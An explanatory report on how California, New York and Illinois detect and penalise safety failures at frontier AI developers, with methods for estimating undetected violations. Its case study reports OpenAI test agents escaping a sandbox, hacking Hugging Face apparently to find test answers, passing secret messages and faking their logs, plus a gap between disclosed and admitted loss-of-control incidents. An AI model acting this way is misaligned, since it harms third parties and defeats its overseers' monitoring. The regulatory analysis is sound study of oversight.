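# How well US state regulators detect and act on safety failures at AI developers

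## The state laws and offices that oversee AI developers

US states oversee the companies that develop advanced AI models in two ways. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety statutes for the most capable models, known as frontier models. In every state, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer (an elected post in most states), can also investigate and sue a company under consumer-protection and nuisance laws that long predate AI. Most of the offices that do this work already had other duties. California's incident reports go to the agency that coordinates its response to wildfires and earthquakes, and New York's will go to a new office inside its financial regulator. A state regulator of AI is any state office, including the attorney general's, that can require information from a developer or bring a case against it.

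Regulators hope to catch two kinds of safety failure. One is a breach of a safety duty, even if nobody is hurt, as when a developer ignores its own published safety plan for a year. The other is an event in which a model causes or nearly causes serious harm, whether or not anyone broke a law.

### Why the states do this work

Congress had still passed no general law on frontier AI at the start of December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on a debate in Washington over whether it should. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the audience that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. JB Pritzker, the Democratic governor of Illinois, gave much the same reason when he signed his state's law in July (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026).

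Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes several attempts by federal politicians to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on such laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026, the White House released a framework that called for a light national standard.

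None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out, and an order to sue a state does not strike down its law. Even so, the pressure has coincided with retreats. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after the developer xAI and the Justice Department sued over the old one but before any court ruled. In Utah, a bill by Fiefia that resembled California's law died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

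A federal statute could change state oversight more thoroughly, because a valid federal law overrides ("preempts") conflicting state laws. In June 2026 a House draft proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The three state laws mainly cover these subjects, but the bar might not apply to them if they are already in force, because it refers to "new" obligations.

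On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different version that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without Obernolte. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month but do not hold the presidency, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any federal law as uncertain. The state laws therefore stand for now, but that could change within a year.

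### Three statutes on one template

California was the first state to enact a frontier AI safety law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a heavily revised version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed in July with SB 315. The three laws are deliberately similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a single regulatory template, and whole paragraphs of the statutes match word for word.

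Two thresholds, one for computing and one for revenue, determine which developers the laws cover. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contain the same two figures.

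| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Developers covered | Above 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500m revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds |
| Must publish | Large developers: a safety framework. All: a transparency report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a yearly independent audit report, with redactions (large developers) |
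| Must report to the state | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; large developers also send summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Incidents within 72 hours; same summaries; a statement of ownership and contacts every two years (large developers) | Incidents within 72 hours; same summaries; a yearly statement of ownership and contacts (large developers) |
| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
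| Enforcer | Attorney general only | Attorney general; the new office can fine over missing or false ownership statements | Attorney general; the agency can fine over missing or false ownership statements |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m for a first violation, $3m for each later one | $1m for a first violation, $3m for each later one |

The central document is the framework, in which a large developer describes how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies, how it secures the models against theft and how it responds to incidents. The laws define a "critical safety incident" by a short list of grave events. The transparency report is more routine. It accompanies each release and covers, for example, the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise the risk assessments in it. Only Illinois requires the yearly audit, which *Illinois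 Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two laws.

All three laws aim at "catastrophic risk", narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that encourages one person's suicide falls outside this definition.

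Under SB 53, a large developer is liable for a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, fails to report an incident, or departs from its own framework. New York's law has the same grounds, and Illinois adds failure to commission the audit. None of these laws makes causing harm a ground for a penalty. They also set no minimum level of safety for the framework, so a company that promises little in its framework has few commitments it could be penalized for breaking.

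Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents and publish transparency reports, but the main penalty clause in each state applies only to large developers. A smaller company that concealed a critical safety incident would therefore violate SB 53 but owe no penalty under it.

Legislators also cut the maximum fines before enactment. An analysis from the California Legislature shows that SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's amendment lowered its two maximums from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, which has revenue just above $500 million.

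### Who does what in California

California splits the work between an office that receives information and an office that can sue. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs the reporting portal through its cybersecurity centre. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the portal's public page, invites confidential reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. Cal OES must review the developers' reports, but reviewing the public's reports is optional.

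Cal OES can do little with a worrying report on its own authority. SB 53 gives it no power to enter a company's premises, demand further documents, impose a fine or order a model off the market. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty. Cal OES may pass incident reports to "appropriate state agencies" after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, but it does not have to tell the attorney general anything. The attorney general does have one direct source under the Act, because employees with safety duties can report concerns to that office themselves.

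So the office that knows about an incident cannot sue over it and may not tell the office that can. This may matter little in practice if the two offices talk to each other. Later states handled reporting differently. New York's office must at least consider sending reports to the attorney general, and it can also write rules, including ones that add to what developers must report. In Illinois, the developer sends each incident report to the emergency agency and the attorney general at the same time, so neither office has to forward it.

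Supporters of the California approach call it "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes a system in which companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. SB 53 clearly gives companies this role, but officials check the claims mainly by reading what companies send them. Verification will depend on what the attorney general can discover by other means.

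### The older powers of attorneys general

Some of those other means are general laws that do not mention AI. All three AI statutes preserve these laws, with clauses stating that the new duties add to existing law and do not limit its remedies. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also preserve generally applicable state law, so powers under these general laws could outlast the AI statutes.

Every state has a statute against deceptive business practices, and many of these statutes also prohibit unfair ones. California's is the Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code. It defines unfair competition as any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice, along with misleading advertising. "Unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" are separate grounds for a suit. A practice is "unlawful" if it violates some other law, so a violation of that law can also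 be the basis for a suit under section 17200. It is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, and the attorney general does not have to show that any customer relied on the deception or lost money. "Unfair" is the least clearly defined ground, and California's courts have not settled on one test for it.

If a developer advertised that its model refuses to help with weapons, but its own tests showed that it often complies, that could be a fraudulent practice even if the developer were too small for SB 53's penalties. The "unlawful" ground might also cover a small developer that hid an incident, since hiding it violates SB 53, but the text of SB 53 does not settle whether a court would allow such a claim.

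The Unfair Competition Law has long capped civil penalties at $2,500 per violation, but the total can far exceed $1 million when a court finds many violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the California Court of Appeal upheld about $302 million in penalties under this law and a companion statute on false advertising. The courts had counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications as violations. A company with millions of users could also accumulate many violations.

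Public nuisance, which is older still and less predictable, is an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares, such as public health or safe passage along a road. A blocked highway is the textbook case. California's Civil Code requires that the interference affect a whole community or neighbourhood, or a considerable number of people, at the same time. The usual remedy is abatement, in which a court orders the defendant to stop the nuisance or pay to clean it up.

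States and cities have tried to extend public nuisance law to harmful products, with mixed results. In 2017 the California Court of Appeal held paint manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the making, marketing and selling of prescription opioids. Courts could rule either way if an attorney general claimed that an AI model was a public nuisance.

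General powers like these let a state punish more conduct, but they do much less to help it learn of safety failures, because they do not require developers to report failures to the attorney general.

### From failure to penalty

For any of these powers to matter, someone must first notice a failure, perhaps an engineer at the company or a victim. Someone must then report it to the state or publish it where an official will see it. An office must choose to pursue it over other matters, and investigators must establish what happened. Finally, a court or a settlement must impose a penalty.

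A loss at any link reduces the result, and the losses multiply:

share of failures penalised = share noticed × share of those reported × share of those selected × share of those investigated × share of those penalised

With invented numbers, suppose that 70% of cases survive each of the five steps. About 17% of failures then end in a penalty. If the state won every case that it investigated, the figure would rise only to 24%, because three-quarters of the failures would have dropped out before anyone drafted a complaint. (Some should drop out. A failure that broke no law may deserve a warning or a new rule, and no fine.)

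Multiplying the first two shares gives the detection rate, which is the proportion of all failures, known and unknown, that the regulator learns of. This rate is the hardest part of the chain to measure because a regulator's files contain only the failures it learned of.

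## How to estimate what a regulator misses

The number of cases a state brings equals the number of failures that happened multiplied by the share the state caught and pursued, so nobody can work out either number from the case count alone. If a state brings two cases against AI developers in a year, the developers may have had two failures or forty. The share also matters to companies, because the penalty they can expect for a violation depends on their chance of getting caught.

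Nursing home inspections show how misleading a count of recorded safety failures can be. State inspectors check American nursing homes against federal standards. *Nursing Homes* (2005), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that inspectors recorded serious deficiencies in about 6% of homes in one state and about 54% in another. Care may well have differed between the two states, but probably not ninefold, and GAO took the gap as a sign of inconsistent inspections. GAO also looked at five large states where serious deficiencies had apparently become much rarer. Federal inspectors re-inspected homes there and, on between 8% and 33% of their visits, found serious deficiencies that the state had missed, so weaker detection may explain at least part of the apparent improvement.

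A rising count is also ambiguous. Bizet (2017) studied safety events at French nuclear stations and found that local monitoring did not change how much care operators took over safety, but did make them follow the reporting guidelines more closely. A closely watched station could therefore report more events than its neighbour without being more dangerous. Counts also depend on judgement. GAO explains that the regulator's staff must decide whether a concern at an American reactor amounts to a violation, and Claims Journal's *Uneven Enforcement Suspected at Nuclear Plants* describes violation counts that vary dramatically by region.

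Researchers have found several ways to estimate what a regulator misses. Each fills the gap in the data with an assumption, so the estimate is only as reliable as that assumption.

### Sending a second inspector

The simplest check is to have someone else inspect the same place. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that sets standards for nursing homes, pays state agencies to inspect each home at least once every 15 months. Federal inspectors then reinspect a small sample of the homes.

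CMS designed these second visits to resemble the first. Its policy calls for a federal team of the same size to arrive 10 to 30 working days after the state team and to examine at least half of the same residents. Whenever the federal team finds a deficiency that the state did not cite, it must also judge whether the state surveyors should have cited it on the evidence they had. (A resident's pressure sore might have developed after they left.)

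GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008) analysed 976 of these paired surveys from fiscal years 2002 to 2007. In 142 of them, about 15%, the state team had missed at least one serious deficiency, which means actual harm to a resident or an immediate risk of death or serious injury. In about 70%, the state team had missed at least one less serious deficiency. In nine states, at least a quarter of the second visits found a missed serious deficiency, while in seven states none did. The state figures are unreliable because they can rest on very few surveys. New Mexico's 33%, for example, is four surveys out of twelve.

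The 15% is a share of all the homes that federal teams visited, including homes with no serious deficiency to miss, so it does not imply that states detect 85% of serious deficiencies. In fiscal year 2007, state surveyors cited about one home in five for something serious. Suppose a state cites 20 of 100 homes for serious deficiencies and misses a serious deficiency at 15. If those 15 are all among the homes it did not cite, then 35 homes had a serious deficiency and the state cited nothing serious at 43% of them. If the 15 are all among the 20 it cited, the state caught at least one serious deficiency at every home that had any. The share of homes with serious deficiencies where the state cited none could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 43%. Even this range is rough, because CMS's regional offices chose many of the homes for particular reasons, and GAO warned against projecting the results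 onto all state surveys.

Re-inspection counts every miss only if the second team finds everything the first could have found, and the federal teams probably did not. They checked the same standards as the state teams and used about as many surveyor-days per home (an average of 12.9 in 2007, against 12.6). Any problem that a home hid from both teams is missing from the data, so the measured misses are a minimum.

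Teams can also notice a problem but rate it as less serious than it is. When GAO included confirmed cases of this, the share of surveys that understated serious problems rose only slightly, to about 16%. GAO's *Nursing Homes* update for fiscal year 2008 reported that this broader share fell from 16.5% to 14.1% in a year, but that teams missed less serious deficiencies slightly more often.

CMS also sent federal surveyors to watch state teams, which seems to have been a much weaker check than the second visits. In Wyoming, four of the twelve second visits found a missed serious deficiency. Yet federal observers watched 18 Wyoming surveys and never rated a team below satisfactory at investigating or at identifying deficiencies. Surveyors may work harder when someone is watching. The observers may also have been lenient, since the regional office that covered Wyoming gave only one low rating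 for identifying deficiencies in 140 observed surveys.

### Waiting for a shock

Sometimes an outside event makes discovery much more likely at some companies than at others. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies when Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Those companies had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also looked for similar fraud at these companies.

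The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody expected Andersen's collapse, so the prospect of extra scrutiny could not have deterred this misconduct.

If misconduct was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients, then

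normal detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

With invented numbers, if 9% of the Andersen group and 3% of the others were caught, the normal detection rate would be one third.

The actual estimates depended on the kind of misconduct. The rate was 0.29 for fraud that auditors exposed, 0.34 for accounting restatements (excluding clerical errors), 0.47 for securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits and 0.52 for enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. Dyck and colleagues prefer an estimate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which pools auditor-exposed fraud with restatements because new auditors were best placed to find both. Shareholder lawsuits exposed alleged fraud at about 3.4% of large companies in an average year, so dividing by 0.33 suggests that about 10% were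 committing it.

The assumption that both groups were equally honest holds up fairly well. On eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no more fraudulent than anyone else's. The researchers also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. (The ratio for securities fraud was still only 0.63, but that comparison rests on 53 cases.)

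Some fraud surely stayed hidden even at former Andersen clients, contrary to the assumption that scrutiny exposed all of it. Other companies also faced closer scrutiny after Enron. Both problems make the estimated detection rate of one third too high, so it is better read as an upper limit.

The one-third figure is also less precise than it sounds. The pooled estimate rests on 21 auditor-exposed frauds and 168 restatements, and a restatement need not involve fraud. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put the rate at one quarter. "Probably less than half" seems a safer summary. The figure also covers discovery by anyone, including auditors and shareholders' lawyers, so it does not measure how often a government office detects fraud, and there is no good reason to apply it to AI.

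### Modelling violations and detection separately

A statistical model can sometimes do the job without a second visit or a scandal. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, took data from more than a thousand inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that oversees reactors. He modelled how often violations occurred in each inspection period, then extended the model to allow for violations that inspectors failed to detect and for violations that persisted from one inspection to the next. In simplified form, the idea is:

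probability of a recorded violation = probability that the plant violates × probability that the inspector catches it

The two probabilities can be estimated separately because they depend on different things. A plant's design or management affects whether it violates a rule, while the inspector's skill affects whether the violation is recorded.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that inspector A records a violation on 30% of visits and inspector B on 15%, at similar plants that are equally likely to be in violation when either inspector visits. B must then catch half as many violations as A, but this doesn't give either inspector's detection rate. If A catches everything, the plants are in violation 30% of the time and B's detection rate is 50%. If A catches only 60% of violations, the plants are in violation half of the time and B's rate is 30%. Both possibilities fit the records equally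 well. To choose between them, the researcher must make a further assumption, such as that the best inspector misses nothing or that the probabilities follow a particular mathematical curve. The data may not help much in checking that assumption.

Estimates of undetected violations can be partly checked against data from outside the inspection records. Feinstein examined how his estimates related to "abnormal occurrences", the regulator's term for unusual events that matter for safety. If the hidden violations are real and dangerous, plants with more of them should have more such events. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) applied a similar model to tax audits, with one equation for how much people evaded and another for the fraction that examiners detected. Its estimate of total unpaid tax was very close to the tax authority's own, which is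 mildly reassuring, though both estimates could be wrong.

The comparison of A and B also only works if they visit similar plants, and regulators rarely assign inspectors at random. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that less experienced nuclear inspectors went disproportionately to plants far from the regulator's regional offices. If remote plants also violate more often, these inspectors could miss enough violations that the number on record looks average, and a model that ignored distance would then estimate an average violation rate for those plants.

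### Comparing two lists

A regulator with two detection channels can estimate how many safety failures it misses the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then fish again. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

Take an invented example in which inspections find 40 violations and tips find 30, with 10 violations on both lists. Tips therefore found 10 of the inspectors' 40, or 25%. If tips find 25% of all violations, and they found 30, then there must be 120:

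estimated total = 40 × 30 / 10 = 120

Together, the lists contain 60 different violations (40 + 30 − 10, because 10 appear on both). The regulator knows of 60 out of an estimated 120, so its estimated detection rate is 50%.

This method assumes that tips are as likely to pick up a violation that inspectors missed as one that inspectors found, which is often untrue. A blatant violation that half the staff can see tends to end up on both lists, and a carefully hidden one on neither. Suppose there are 120 easy violations and 80 that neither channel can find. Inspectors find a third of the easy ones (40), tips find a quarter (30), and a twelfth (10) land on both lists. The regulator has the same three numbers as before and again estimates 120 violations, but the true total is 200 and the detection rate is 30%.

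The estimate can also be too high if employees mostly report violations that inspectors cannot see, because few violations will then appear on both lists. With 5 on both lists, the formula gives 240. Officials will also overestimate the total if they fail to notice that a vaguely worded tip and an inspection finding describe the same violation. A third list can help show whether two channels tend to find the same cases, but the number of violations that every channel misses is still guesswork.

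### What a handful of developers allows

Only a handful of companies have the heaviest duties under the state AI laws, which is too few for most of these methods to estimate a detection rate across companies. Feinstein's approach needs far more inspections than exist. Even if Illinois's yearly audits counted as inspections, ten developers would take a century to accumulate a thousand.

The Andersen design fails for a similar reason. It yielded only 21 frauds exposed by auditors, even with a sample of 2,757 companies. A scandal at one AI developer would create a comparison group of one. Officials could still estimate the minimum number of failures the state had missed by listing the older failures that came to light and checking how many it already knew about. A gap between a developer's public count of incidents and the count that investigators report, as at OpenAI, is this weaker kind of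 evidence.

The overlap method is unreliable when the lists are short. If company reports reveal four critical safety incidents and tips reveal three, with one on both lists, the estimated total is 12. A second match would cut the estimate to 6, and with no matches the formula would divide by zero.

Estimating missed events within a company is more promising than estimating missed companies. A developer may log thousands of safety-related events a year and decide that almost none of them need reporting. Outside reviewers could take a random sample of the unreported events and judge for themselves whether each should have been reported, much as federal surveyors recheck decisions in nursing homes. If they checked 300 events and agreed with the developer every time, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its decisions not to report were wrong. In a log of 50,000 events, 1%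 would still be 500 unreported incidents, so it would help to sample the most worrying events more heavily. This method would also miss any events that the developer never logged.

The overlap method could work at this scale too. Two teams of testers could attack the same model separately and compare the flaws they found, which might number in the dozens. Both teams would probably find the same easy flaws, so the method would underestimate how many they missed. It would also count flaws in a model, most of which are not safety failures under the state laws.

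Of these options, reviewing the developer's log comes closest to measuring what the state misses, but it requires access to the log. Cal OES cannot demand such a review, so in California it would need either the developer's consent or an investigation by the attorney general.

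## What companies must report about themselves

Cal OES cannot demand a developer's logs, so it depends mainly on the developer to tell it about a safety failure. SB 53 requires developers to report confidentially to the office after a "critical safety incident". Large developers must also send it regular confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally.

### Deadlines and secrecy in California

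A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. According to the text in AGORA, the report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to explain the cause, attach logs or name the people and companies affected. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but has no duty to.

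The deadline falls to 24 hours if the incident poses "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, which need not be Cal OES. This rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

Both deadlines run from discovery, so a developer that monitors its models poorly may owe no report for months. For example, Kyla Guru of the developer Anthropic testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that her company reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs after a rival, OpenAI, disclosed an incident in July (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). The review, which Anthropic might not have done without OpenAI's disclosure, found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations.

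Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could give the state early warning about unreleased models, because a large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. But because the summaries cover assessments rather than events, a developer could give its general view of the risk and leave out a model's recent escape, unless the omission made the summary materially misleading. Cal OES must review incident reports, but SB 53 does not require it to review the summaries.

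The public can't see either kind of report, because both are exempt from California's Public Records Act. Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may read the reports on internal use. Secrecy may make developers more candid, but it also stops journalists and researchers from noticing that a report is missing or incomplete. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are so few developers, this report may contain little more than a count of incidents.

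Cal OES may also let developers follow a federal incident reporting standard instead of California's, if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. That standard need not require any report to California, so the state could stop receiving incident reports while SB 53 remained in force.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The first serious test of these rules came six months after they took effect. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of exercises measuring how well models find and exploit software flaws. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages.

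The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently because they inferred it might hold the test answers. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company said the models had opened five customer datasets, all apparently linked to cybersecurity tests.

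Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing only days later.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

SB 53 has four definitions of a critical safety incident, and companies must report any event that meets at least one of them. The intrusion clearly does not meet two of the definitions, very probably does not meet another, and arguably meets the remaining one.

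| Key words in SB 53 | The Hugging Face intrusion | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model, resulting in death or bodily injury | Agents took credentials and opened datasets; no known theft of a frontier model's weights and no known injury | No |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | An unsupervised cyberattack, but with no known harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion | Very probably not |
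| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control; no known injury | No |
| A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Agents hid messages and faked logs during a hacking test | Disputed |

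In the second row, a catastrophic risk normally "materialises" only when catastrophic harm occurs. A lawyer could argue that smaller harm is enough if the attack could foreseeably have caused a catastrophe. The wording leaves some room for that reading, but the reading would stretch the ordinary meaning of "materialization".

Only the definition based on deception requires no harm. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. It cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Faking logs looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring.

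SB 53's exclusion for evaluations may not cover the test OpenAI was running. KQED says the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but the exclusion covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to defeat its controls. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tested whether models could exploit software flaws, and had not told them to leave the sandbox. KQED also describes an Anthropic researcher challenging a model to break out of an isolated system, which comes much closer to the exclusion. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test naturally elicits attempts to get around controls, and that it was running the models "with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*).

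The remaining criterion is "materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 53 does not specify the baseline for that increase. Agents that can find an unknown flaw and attack another company for days without human direction seem more dangerous than agents that cannot. But John Lindsay of OpenAI told the August hearing that the incident required an unusual combination of conditions, including reduced safeguards, that did not represent normal use of the company's models.

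The law's stated purposes leave it unclear whether companies must report incidents involving unreleased prototypes. One legislative finding describes incident reporting as a way to monitor AI "post-deployment", which would not include a prototype. But another says that reports should help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. An analysis for the California State Assembly likewise describes a mechanism for tracking "severe or high-risk events", which suggests that harm need not have happened yet.

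Cal OES took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, the deputy director for its homeland security division, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings on the faked logs, when there was less public evidence of deception. But a spokesperson later defended the law's limited scope, telling Mission Local that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

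OpenAI could therefore have owed a report even though no one was physically injured and the event began in a test, and there is a reasonable argument that it did. If so, the report was due in early August, 15 days after OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI had to report.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name them. Snow's statement does not settle the question either, because a developer can report an event that falls below the threshold.

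Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that SB 53 left "gaping holes" in what the state would learn about cyberattacks. OpenAI itself called for amendments to the law in August (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Ziosi and colleagues, who generally support California's approach, also conclude that the state will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

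### Faster reports in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois will apply a 72-hour reporting deadline from January 2027. Under that deadline, a report on the Hugging Face intrusion would have been due in late July, while OpenAI was still investigating. Early reports could help a regulator warn other companies about a flaw, though they will often contain mistakes.

Despite the shorter deadline, few additional events are reportable in New York and Illinois, because both states use much the same list of grave incidents as California. The same dispute over deception and testing could arise in either state. New York's new office could avoid it by using its rule-making power to require a report whenever a model reaches an outside network without permission, even if no one is harmed. Cal OES cannot similarly widen SB 53's definition of a reportable incident.

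### Twenty-seven published incidents and more than eighty admitted

After the July intrusion, OpenAI began voluntarily publishing other incidents. On 16 September it adopted a policy of disclosing them "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating by then, and he sued the company in November.

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time of the suit but had told investigators about more than 80, according to International Business Times UK. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI admitted "it lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also said the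 company had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of incidents. OpenAI told NPR that the suit singled it out over a problem every major developer has identified, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, the public could read about at most a third of the incidents OpenAI had identified. An investigation with legal powers produced a much higher count than voluntary publication had. This is good evidence that a company's public list can be badly incomplete, even when the company has promised to lean towards disclosure.

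The difference is much weaker evidence of lawbreaking. The incidents range from agents using the internet during a test to an attack on another company, and International Business Times UK notes that 80 incidents does not mean 80 successful attacks. If Cal OES's reading of SB 53 is correct, OpenAI may not have had to report any of them. Some of the difference could also reflect a delay between finding an incident and publishing it, or a broader definition of "incident" in the answer to investigators. No court has tested the allegation.

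No one can calculate the state's detection rate from 27 and 80 either. The 80 includes only incidents that OpenAI noticed, and according to NPR, the company has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, so the true total could be well above 80. Cal OES may also have had confidential reports on some of the incidents that the public had not heard about.

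If Cal OES applies the same threshold to the other incidents as to the Hugging Face incident, its first yearly summary could list no critical safety incidents for a year in which one developer says it lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

### What Cruise left out

In California, a company has already left the most important fact out of its account of an accident. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

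The next day, Cruise staff met with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. According to the DMV's suspension order, Cruise staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped and did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. It then asked Cruise for the complete recording and received it on 13 October.

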